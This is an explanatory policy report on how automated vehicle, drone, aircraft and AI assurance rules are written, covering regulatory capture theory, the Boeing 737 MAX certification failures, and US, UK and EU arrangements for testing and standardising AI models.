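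PAS 1883, the 2020 specification on operating conditions, is the easiest to trace into later work. It sorts the conditions into scenery (such as junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (such as traffic). ISO 34503, which Siddartha Khastgir also led, has the same three main categories. The AVSC published a best practice on the same subject in 2020, so such a document could be written without British public funding.

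The route into British law was different. In 2018 the government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, two independent law reform bodies, to review how the law should treat automated vehicles. They consulted companies, insurers, safety groups and others in three rounds. Their final report in January 2022 made 75 recommendations, and the Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024.

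The Act reflects several of the Commissions' proposals. The government must authorise a vehicle before it can legally count as self-driving, and must specify where and in what circumstances it may drive itself. A company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives. A person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge", is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives while the system is in control. The test for self-driving is whether the vehicle can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it, not which SAE level it meets.

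The Act also makes it a crime for the responsible company to give false safety information or withhold relevant information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. After the Cruise crash, American authorities had to rely on permit conditions, reporting rules and a general law against false records. The Law Commissions had recommended a specific offence before that crash.

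Parliament required ministers to publish a statement of safety principles rather than writing a driving test into the Act. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is a higher benchmark than the average driver, whose record includes crashes caused by drink and fatigue. It is still far from an objective test in the American sense, because somebody has to decide how a careful and competent driver would behave.

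The government consulted on a draft of the principles in 2026. They cover obeying traffic rules, keeping control, anticipating hazards, adapting to road and weather conditions, behaving predictably, staying within defined limits, and protecting vulnerable road users. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supports the draft as a "strong and sensible foundation", but the association, which represents transport technology companies, wants clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence. British companies are asking for some of the certainty that American law requires. Their government can put broad principles into force first and add tests later. This gives it more room to learn but leaves early applicants less sure of what will pass.

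In June 2025 the government set out a plan to allow commercial pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services from spring 2026 and to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. It needs the safety principles, further regulations and an authorisation process before it can do that.

### The UN regulation

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) is the UN body in which governments agree on vehicle rules. Its expert groups drafted a regulation on automated driving systems over several years. Government officials led the groups and industry associations took part, but only governments and the European Union can vote on the result. This arrangement is more like the one behind SORA, the drone risk method, than like an American rulemaking committee.

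WP.29 works under two treaties, so the project has two versions. Countries in the 1958 agreement, which include most of Europe and Japan, use type approval and recognise each other's approvals. The 1998 agreement also includes countries without type approval, such as the United States, and produces global technical regulations. A country that votes for one of these regulations must start its own adoption process but does not have to finish it.

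The draft relies mainly on a safety case, in which the manufacturer must argue, with evidence, that its system poses no unreasonable risk in the conditions it was built for. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, a set of internal procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life. Assessors audit these procedures and examine the safety case, then check some of the claims through tests on tracks and public roads. If the manufacturer relies on simulation, it must show that the simulator is credible. After the vehicle goes on sale, the manufacturer must monitor how it performs and report safety problems.

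Combining these methods helps because a track test covers few situations and a well-written safety case may rest on a false assumption. An assessor can use the track to test a doubtful claim in the safety case, and reports from the road may later reveal something both missed. The result still depends heavily on the assessor's skill, and few authorities have much experience with these systems.

NHTSA asked for American comments on the draft in January 2026, when Morrison said WP.29 might vote on it later in the year. One reply came from a coalition run by the energy security group SAFE (2026), which sees automated driving as a key part of the global race to set AI standards. By the end of July, Morrison was describing a framework on which countries had "come together", and he thought the Europeans had already adopted it. His remarks suggest that the vote had gone ahead, but they are weak evidence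 of what WP.29 adopted or when. He may have been thinking partly of the EU's own approval rules for small series of fully automated vehicles, which have existed since 2022.

Morrison said that the framework was not specific enough for US standards and was closer to the "less objective approaches" of European regulation. A company could therefore prepare one safety case for several countries that follow the UN text but be unable to use it to certify a car in the United States. Morrison called the framework a starting point and wanted to help develop it further. If A2SCEND produces repeatable competency tests, NHTSA could propose adding them to the global regulation, which would give assessors a firmer basis for checking safety cases.

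## How regulatory capture happens and what limits it

Companies helped write many of the drone and vehicle rules they will have to obey. This gives them a motive to weaken the rules, but this is poor evidence of capture. Scholars have disagreed about how common capture is and what it takes to prove it.

### Stigler's market for regulation

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires the regulation that governs it, and that this regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

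Stigler treated regulation as a product that politicians supply. He identified four ways for firms to profit from the state's power to compel people: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, controls on substitute or complementary products, and fixed prices. Firms usually prefer barriers to subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of a subsidy. In return, they give politicians campaign contributions, help at elections and jobs. A firm may have a fortune at stake in a rule, but most voters lose too little from it to have a reason to learn about it.

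Stigler's evidence was thin. He found, for example, that American states where railways carried freight over shorter distances, and so competed more directly with trucks, set stricter limits on truck weight. Railways may have lobbied for those limits. But Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, describe another possible explanation. Shorter freight journeys may be a sign of a denser population, and heavy trucks are more dangerous where more people live.

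The theory also fitted later events badly. Within about a decade, the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking, removing barriers that protected established firms, and Congress had passed environmental laws that industry opposed.

### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a much higher standard of proof. They want anyone who alleges capture to:

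- give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's
- show that the industry intended this, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move

They accept that this standard will miss some real cases of capture, but they think false diagnoses are more common. Almost any regulation makes somebody richer, so a researcher who looks for beneficiaries will find some even where there was no capture.

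Capture can also be partial. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if industry influence reduces a regulation's benefits but the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong if the public would be better off scrapping the regulation or replacing it completely. In the volume's conclusion, they write that there is no longer compelling evidence for the older view that powerful firms inevitably get their way.

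Stigler worried mostly about firms that use regulation to keep competitors out. Companies can also persuade an agency to weaken its rules or stop enforcing them, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Corrosive capture is more relevant to drones and automated vehicles, because companies in both fields have mostly asked for fewer restrictions.

Money and jobs are the obvious means of influence. A politician may want a company's donations, or an official may hope to work for the company. *Regulatory Capture*, a law article, classes bribes and promises of future jobs as corruption rather than capture, but Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture covers influence by any means.

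Even an official who wants nothing from a company can come to see a problem as the industry does if companies supply most of the data, the vocabulary and the people to talk to. James Kwak, a contributor to Carpenter and Moss's volume, calls this cultural capture. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney predicted something similar, telling a railway president that the longer the federal railway regulator existed, the more it would "take the business and railroad view of things". Writers have quoted his letter ever since as proof of capture, although it contains only a prediction.

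Influence through money or jobs needs different remedies from dependence on companies' information. A ban on taking industry jobs does not help an official who has no other source of information. In the drone and vehicle programmes, this dependence is much better documented than influence through money or jobs. Cruise's crash reports, for example, omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Government auditors of the drone programmes did not trace any provision to a donation or a job offer, but they were examining management and not looking for such links.

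### Did companies capture the drone and vehicle rules?

Applying the test requires defining the public interest, and Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that statutes can serve as one measure of it. Aviation law requires the FAA to ensure both "the safety of aircraft and the efficient use of airspace", and Congress ordered the agency to propose a rule on BVLOS flight. A rule that lets more drones fly is therefore consistent with what Congress asked for, unless it puts people in other aircraft in much more danger for a small gain in efficiency.

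The right-of-way provision is the best candidate for capture in the proposed BVLOS rule. Drone companies and their commercial allies held just over half the seats on the committee, and the FAA adopted a version of the committee's right-of-way plan. Harm to the public is much harder to show, because nobody has good data on how often drones would collide with aircraft that do not broadcast their position. The companies may well have believed the committee's argument that drones would save lives. The FAA also refused them some of what they wanted, such as voluntary safety reporting.

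This is good evidence of industry influence, but it does not prove capture. A few years of collision records from drones flown under the final rule could help settle the question.

Patrick Egan alleges in *AAAC, and BEYOND, The No-Confidence Game* (sUAS News) that the same group of vendors has controlled the drone committees at the FAA and two standards bodies. If he is right, those companies had many chances to influence the rules, but he does not show what they did with those chances.

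For automated vehicles, there are hardly any rules to test for capture, because A2SCEND has not yet produced its competency standards. The withdrawal of AV STEP looks more like capture, of the corrosive kind, since NHTSA dropped the programme after industry groups objected to its terms. But the agency had a reasonable argument that few companies would join, and some other critics had wanted the programme to be mandatory.

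A rule that benefits industry may also serve the public, so industry benefit alone does not show capture. NHTSA's 2025 changes to crash reporting, for example, reduced companies' paperwork and made the data easier to compare with data on human drivers' crashes.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Officials may never propose a strict rule because they expect companies to fight it, and a researcher who studies only published proposals would miss this.

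### Private meetings and the remote identification rule

Tyler Brennan, a drone user, and his shop RaceDayQuads asked a federal appeals court to strike down the FAA's remote identification rule. They argued that it allowed surveillance without a warrant, and that private contacts had shaped it without the public's knowledge.

In early 2020, while the public was commenting on the proposed rule, the FAA convened a group of companies called the Cohort to help with the technical requirements for identifying drones over the internet. It left the details of the meetings out of the public record. Brennan also objected to the FAA's drone traffic trials with NASA and to a demonstration at the FBI Academy.

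The court rejected the whole challenge in July 2022. Pillard (2022) wrote for the court in *Brennan v. Dickson* that the law does not explicitly ban private contacts in this kind of rulemaking. Such contacts can invalidate a rule if they may have "materially influenced" it, but Brennan had not shown that these did. The FAA had consulted the Cohort about internet identification, which Brennan himself opposed, and then dropped it in favour of radio broadcasts. The agency had also forbidden Cohort members to discuss the proposed rule at the meetings and told them to send any comments to the public docket.

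The court's treatment of the NASA trials is less convincing, because the opinion gets the order of events wrong. Pillard wrote that the first phase ended in October 2019, after comments on the proposed rule had closed, but the FAA did not publish the proposal until 31 December 2019. She also placed the second phase after the final rule, but those trials ended in November 2020, about two months before the FAA published the final rule. The trials could therefore have influenced the rule. Her other reason, that the FAA did not discuss the trials in the rule or rely on them, is sounder.

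The case provides some evidence against capture of this rule, since the companies that wanted internet identification lost. But the court only had to decide whether undisclosed contacts had affected the outcome. If the FAA had kept the internet requirement, it would have found it much harder to show that the meetings were harmless. And companies that persuade an agency openly, through public comments, do not break this law even if the resulting rule is bad for everyone else.

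### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The clearest failure of letting a company help certify its own product comes from crewed aviation. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

Both had new flight-control software called MCAS, which Boeing added because the model's larger engines made it less stable in certain conditions. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots and relied on a single sensor that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. In each crash, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots could not recover.

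Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, the FAA lets a unit inside the manufacturer do some of the work of checking an airliner's design. The people in that unit represent the FAA but remain company employees. By 2016, the FAA had delegated 87% of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

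Democratic staff who wrote the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) documented several warnings that Boeing kept from the agency or played down:

- **2012:** A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Four of Boeing's delegated representatives knew about the test, but the staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing had no legal duty to disclose it.
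- **2013:** Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A delegated representative agreed.
- **2015:** A delegated representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. Boeing still delivered the aircraft with MCAS dependent on one sensor.
- **2016:** Boeing approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Hours later, it asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

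Boeing also surveyed its delegated representatives in 2016. Of those who replied, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The House staff blamed regulatory capture in the MAX case, which comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test than anything in the drone or vehicle programmes. The 2013 plan is rare direct evidence that a company intended to reduce scrutiny. FAA managers had also sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, for example over lightning protection on the 787.

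But part of the failure was ignorance rather than deference. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, so officials could hardly have been deferring to Boeing over a risk they did not know about. The OIG also concluded that the delegation programme did not make Boeing's representatives independent enough.

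The criticism came from both parties. In a separate investigation ordered by the Senate Commerce Committee's Republican chairman, committee staff found that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the FAA was recertifying the aircraft.

### What changed after the crashes

HSToday reported that during the 2020 recertification, the FAA itself decided whether Boeing's design changes met the regulations. That December, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems that act without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and the Act forbids managers to interfere with these employees' work. Before the FAA delegates decisions on critical design features, it must also check the company's assumptions about how pilots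 will react.

In September 2022, the FAA went further and required companies to investigate every allegation of interference and report the results. Delegated employees can now speak to FAA certification officials at any time. This addresses the fear of speaking up that a Boeing survey had found, though a formal right may not reassure someone whose promotion depends on a Boeing manager.

Boeing has since regained the task of issuing airworthiness certificates, the last check on each aircraft as it leaves the factory. The FAA had taken over this task for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, and in October 2024 it still had no criteria for handing authority back. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years. From September, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks, which the FAA (2025) said would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly.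 The FAA (2026) reported that its findings on production quality over eight months were similar to Boeing's, and it let Boeing issue all the certificates from 20 July.

Having the FAA and Boeing check aircraft in alternating weeks was a sensible way to compare them, because the aircraft came from the same factories. But Boeing knew about the comparison, and the FAA announced the result without figures. The comparison also concerned manufacturing quality, whereas MCAS was a design flaw. Final checks can miss manufacturing faults too. The FAA was issuing the certificates itself when Boeing delivered the MAX that lost a door panel in flight in January 2024.

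The FAA has kept closer control of design. The agency says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, pilot behaviour and other safety-critical subjects before approving the MAX-7 in August 2026 (FAA, 2026). The review took almost a decade. Some of that time went to technical problems, including an engine anti-ice system that Boeing had to redesign, so it is hard to say how much the closer scrutiny added. The FAA certified the MAX under a rule for changed versions of older designs. The inspector general's office recommended updating that rule and still lists the recommendation as open.

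### Safeguards and their costs

The evidence on how to prevent capture comes mostly from single cases, and some safeguards have much more of it than others.

A balanced committee makes it harder for one group to outvote everyone else. The crewed-aviation groups on the BVLOS committee, for example, were too few to block its report. But a small charity with a seat would still have fewer engineers than Amazon. A balanced committee may also take longer to agree, or agree on less.

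Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a stronger limit on capture, called tripartism, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A public-interest group would see all the information the regulator has, take part in its negotiations with companies and have the same right as the regulator to take a company to court. Other groups could compete for the role, which would discourage the current holder from getting too close to the industry. Government funding would give the group time and expertise, but the government may choose to fund mild critics. The group may also pursue its supporters' interests rather than the public's. Lee County's withdrawal from the first drone pilot programme showed that money affects who can take part.

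Publishing dissents takes little effort. The crewed-aviation groups' letters of dissent may have helped persuade the FAA to reopen comments on right of way, although the same groups could have objected through ordinary public comments. But members may be less willing to compromise if they can publish a dissent.

The evidence for open data is stronger. For example, outside researchers could calculate Waymo's crash rate because the company published its mileage. But companies worry about revealing trade secrets, and some will share less if disclosure is voluntary. Publication also depends on what a company has to disclose. For example, an open database of everything Boeing gave the FAA would not have included the ten-second simulator test.

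An agency with its own experts can ask better questions. The FAA's Boeing oversight office had just 47 employees, World of Aviation reported, and its engineers struggled to balance certification work with oversight. Hiring more engineers would be expensive because the FAA competes with industry for them. They would also need enough authority for their judgements to affect decisions, since FAA managers overruled specialists who found problems on Boeing aircraft.

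Limits on moves from regulators to industry address officials' personal incentives. US law already bars an airline or aircraft manufacturer from using a former FAA inspector or safety engineer who oversaw the company to represent it before the agency for two years. The evidence that job moves affect decisions is often circumstantial. Carpenter and Moss describe a US telecoms commissioner who joined a regulated company just over a year after casting pivotal votes for industry-friendly decisions, and they treat the case as plausible but unproven. Longer bans could also discourage the specialists that agencies most need to hire.

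Independent accident investigation has a clearer record in the MAX case. The National Transportation Safety Board does not certify aircraft, so it had no approval to defend. In 2019 it questioned the assumptions about how pilots respond to several alerts at once, and the FAA later required changes to the MAX-7 that addressed the board's recommendations. However, investigations are expensive and usually begin after someone has been hurt, and the board cannot force the FAA to act.

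Expiry dates make an agency reconsider a permission it might otherwise leave in place. Zoox's exemption lasts two years and Boeing's delegated authority lasts three. But officials can renew a permission or programme without examining it closely. When the Integration Pilot Program expired, for example, the FAA replaced it with BEYOND but carried over some of its weaknesses. Short terms also make investment riskier for companies, and each renewal takes up staff time.

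Companies can reasonably object that a regulator that shuts them out will lack information it needs. The FAA learned from operators that equipment for detecting other aircraft was too expensive to use on long routes, and its staff would have struggled to find this out alone. But a regulator can get such information without giving companies a vote. The aviation authorities that wrote SORA consulted industry on drafts, and the FAA asked the Cohort for technical advice while keeping the proposed rule off the agenda. Working closely with a company also does not guarantee that a regulator will be well informed. The FAA delegated most of the MAX's certification to Boeing's own staff and did not fully understand the safety assessments of MCAS until an aircraft had crashed.

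## How governments and companies now write AI assurance standards

In the United States and Britain, government staff test advanced AI models by agreement with the companies that develop them. The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act, and relies on companies, outside experts and standards bodies to help work out how to comply with it. The main arrangements in late 2026 differ in who pays and in how much outsiders can see:

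| Arrangement | Participants | Funding | Subject | Public output | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US centre for AI testing | Federal evaluators and five developers | Federal government, $10 million a year | Capabilities that matter for national security | Had stopped publishing reports by August 2026 | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government researchers and leading developers | British government, about $80 million a year | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Research, testing software and some results | None |
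| UK assurance roadmap | Assurance firms, professional bodies and government | Clients' fees and an £11 million public fund | Auditors' skills, ethics and access to information | Planned code of ethics and skills framework | None |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts, developers and other groups | Commission for the drafting, developers for compliance | General-purpose models | The code, and some summaries of safety reports | Voluntary way to show compliance with a binding law |
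| European standards committee | Experts sent by national standards bodies | Mostly the experts' employers | High-risk uses, such as recruitment | Drafts for comment and finished standards | Presumption of conformity once the Commission cites a standard |
| EU regulatory sandboxes | National authorities and companies | National governments | Individual systems before sale | Annual reports | Protection from some fines |

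### Voluntary testing in the United States

The American centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, which lets evaluators find out what a model could do for someone who got past them. Experts from other agencies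 may take part, and some tests can happen in classified settings. By May, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

The centre has since lost two directors. One lost the job within days in April, and the successor resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The centre's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Two former officials also said that staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry, while others hope the White House connection will bring the centre more money. Neither outcome has been documented.

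An unpublished test result can still help a developer fix a problem or help the government learn of one, but it can't give outsiders any confidence in the model.

The White House has been secretive about its wider plans too. On 3 August it announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it did not disclose the document, the measures or a start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the framework covers models' hacking abilities. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). The government has a good reason to keep the questions in a hacking test secret, but that reason does not apply to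 the rules about who takes the test and what happens afterwards.

NIST has been more open about a separate platform, the AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Developers cannot train a model on test questions they have never seen, so results from such data are harder to inflate.

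On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised to adopt internal controls, hire an "independent external auditor" to assess whether those controls work, and have a board committee review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). An auditor could therefore approve a company's controls without testing any of its models.

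Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start. According to the accord's text, it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but it does not require them to use any.

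### Testing and auditing in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute also depends on developers for access to models. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its staff test whether models could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and how easily users can defeat the safeguards. They have published research, some test results and their testing software, Inspect, which anyone can download. The institute has always said that it is not a regulator and does not certify any model as safe.

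That leaves ordinary commercial assurance, such as an audit of a bank's lending model, to private firms. Customers in that market cannot easily tell a good auditor from a bad one. In its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (2025), the technology department considered three remedies: certifying auditors, certifying their methods, and having the national accreditation body approve their firms. It thought certifying auditors was the most promising, but the field had not yet agreed on what a competent AI auditor should know.

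The department therefore planned to begin with a consortium that would write a voluntary code of ethics, then a skills framework, and work out what information companies should give auditors. Leaving certification until later makes sense, because a certificate awarded before anyone had defined competence would mislead customers. In the meantime, however, a company can choose a weak auditor and still advertise the audit. The department also promised £11 million for new assurance methods, with the first applications due in spring 2026.

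### The EU code for general-purpose models

The AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The details are in a code of practice that 13 independent experts drafted in about ten months, with contributions from roughly 1,000 companies, academics and other groups. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

The safety chapter concerns only the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. A developer that signs must assess at least four risks:

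- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

The developer must then send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model. It must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer searched properly for a qualified evaluator and found none. It must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The AI Office sees the full reports, and the public gets summaries only where publication would help to assess or reduce the risks.

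Developers can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, or sign only part of it, as xAI did with the safety chapter. But the Act's duties still apply to them, so they must show compliance another way. From August 2026 the Commission could fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforceable duties give the code much more practical force than the American agreements, although both are voluntary.

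### How a standard creates a presumption of conformity

Different rules in the Act cover high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses students. The Act states these requirements in broad terms. For example, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate level of accuracy". A harmonised standard is meant to define what level is appropriate.

The process has several steps:

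1. The Commission asks one or more of the three recognised European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) for a standard.
2. Experts draft it, and national standards bodies collect comments and vote.
3. The Commission checks the result against the law.
4. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*.
5. The law then presumes that a system built to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers.

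This last step is called the presumption of conformity. A national authority can still investigate the system and rebut the presumption with evidence that the system breaks the law. A company can ignore the standard, but then has to show in its own way that its system complies with the law.

For most high-risk uses, the company assesses its own system, with or without a standard. For biometric identification, the company may choose self-assessment only if it has applied the harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, an independent body must check the system. The people who write those standards therefore help decide how many of these systems an independent body checks.

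The closest equivalent in aviation is a means of compliance, such as the ASTM method that the FAA accepted for remote identification of drones. The main difference is that the FAA can still refuse a drone maker's declaration, whereas a company in Europe can sell recruitment software without a regulator accepting its declaration first. A gap in the standard could therefore go unnoticed until someone complains or an authority investigates.

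### Why the European standards are late

CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a committee called JTC 21. In 2023 the Commission asked it for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, but the committee missed the April 2025 deadline.

The standards writers could not simply copy international standards, which was part of the difficulty. The European Commission's research centre had pointed out that ISO's existing documents on AI management dealt largely with risks to the organisation using AI, whereas the EU AI Act covers risks to other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Engineers also had very little experience of writing tests for discrimination, though they had long written them for physical hazards such as electric shock.

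In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures. Small groups would finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard that did well in its public enquiry could skip the final vote. They aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026, about 20 months after the original deadline. The Commission must then check the standards before it publishes references to them.

The delay led to a change in the law. In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted an amendment that moved the deadline for the listed high-risk uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The deadline for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices is August 2028. The duties are unchanged. The FAA delayed enforcing remote identification for a similar reason.

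Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and the changes "more cosmetic than real", since the EU mostly gave itself more time. This fairly describes the amendment's effect on high-risk systems, but the extra time has some value if companies would otherwise have had to comply with requirements before anyone had fully explained them.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed wider changes to standard-setting to cut the average time from six years to four. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the Commission wants firmer deadlines, contributions from other standards organisations, and permission to use interim drafts to support conformity. It would also clarify when it can write "common specifications" itself if a standard is not ready. Companies that dislike a draft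 gain less from delaying it if officials can issue their own text.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop and test a system under an authority's supervision for a limited time. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required every EU country to have at least one sandbox running by August 2026. Access is generally free for small companies.

The authority advises the company on how the Act applies to its system and writes a report at the end. The company can use the report when it seeks approval, and officials elsewhere must take it into account. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, but it remains liable for any harm it causes. The report becomes public only if the company and the authority both agree, so other companies may learn little from it.

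Spain started its sandbox early and chose 12 high-risk systems for it in April 2025. In December its AI supervisory agency drew on the sandbox to publish 16 guides to complying with the Act. The guides are a fairly clear example of a trial leading to written guidance, although they are not binding and cannot replace the European standards.

Britain's medicines regulator has run a narrower scheme, AI Airlock, since 2024. In its pilot, the regulator used four AI medical products to look for places where existing medical device rules did not fit them. A sandbox for one kind of product lets regulators ask more specific questions than one for every high-risk use, and officials who already regulate that product can act on the answers.

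### Evidence of company influence

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) was an early attempt to describe how industry influences American AI policy. Of the 17 policy experts interviewed, 15 mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies affect which problems officials work on. Lobbying and other advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9. The experts worried mostly that regulatory capture would lead to weak regulation or none. The study provides a useful list of kinds of influence to look for, but it reports what a small group believed and does not trace any rule to a company.

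Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies and 9% came from civil society. Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google all had people on the committee. The FAA's committee for long-distance drone flight had a similar commercial share.

CEN and CENELEC describe their process as open and consensual, and point out that national bodies, not individual experts, vote on standards. This reasonably answers the concern about headcount, but not the one about drafting, because the people who can attend dozens of technical meetings write most of the text, and large companies can pay someone to attend. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency in how the standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency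 around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). More openness would make it easier to check who asked for which clause.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that model developers had better access than everyone else to the drafting of the code of practice. Developers attended separate workshops with the experts who led the drafting. Most other participants joined large online meetings, where they could submit questions and vote for the ones they wanted answered. The Commission had reason to consult developers separately, because only they could say whether some measures were practical, but that does not explain why critics of the industry could not have had similar meetings.

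The drafts give mixed evidence of industry influence. The third draft, in March 2025, moved several risks, including large-scale discrimination, to a list that developers only had to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. Companies had wanted a shorter list of compulsory risks, so they may have influenced the change. The drafters could also justify it by the Act's definition of systemic risk, which concerns dangers specific to the most capable models. However, the final code kept outside evaluation despite industry objections.

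Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, presented industry's involvement as an advantage, saying that stakeholders had helped to design the code and that it was "aligned with their needs". But Meta said that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act, and Google signed it but warned that it could slow the development of AI in Europe. These complaints are weak evidence against regulatory capture, since a company has a reason to complain about any rule it hopes to soften later.

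OpenAI asked policymakers to give the federal testing centre more money and support, the Associated Press reported. In 2025 it had also proposed that companies working with the centre get relief from state AI laws. A better-funded centre would probably serve the public, but if voluntary federal tests replaced binding state rules, there could be less oversight overall.

### Licensed verifiers and who pays them

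Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed what they call regulatory markets. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a limit on some risk, and license private verifiers to check that developers achieved them. Developers would choose a verifier and pay it. The government would monitor the verifiers and withdraw the licence of any that did poor work.

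A California bill, SB 813, adapted the idea in 2025. As introduced, it would have encouraged developers to take part by making certification a defence in some lawsuits over harm their models caused.

Supporters argue that private verifiers could hire specialists at market salaries and update their tests faster than an agency can amend a rule. Competition might also produce better methods. But developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient verifier, and the government would need enough expertise to notice. If verification also gave developers a legal defence, people harmed by a serious fault the verifier missed might have more trouble getting compensation than if nobody had checked the model.

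Other proposals try to break the financial link between AI companies and their evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies select. It proposes an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators.

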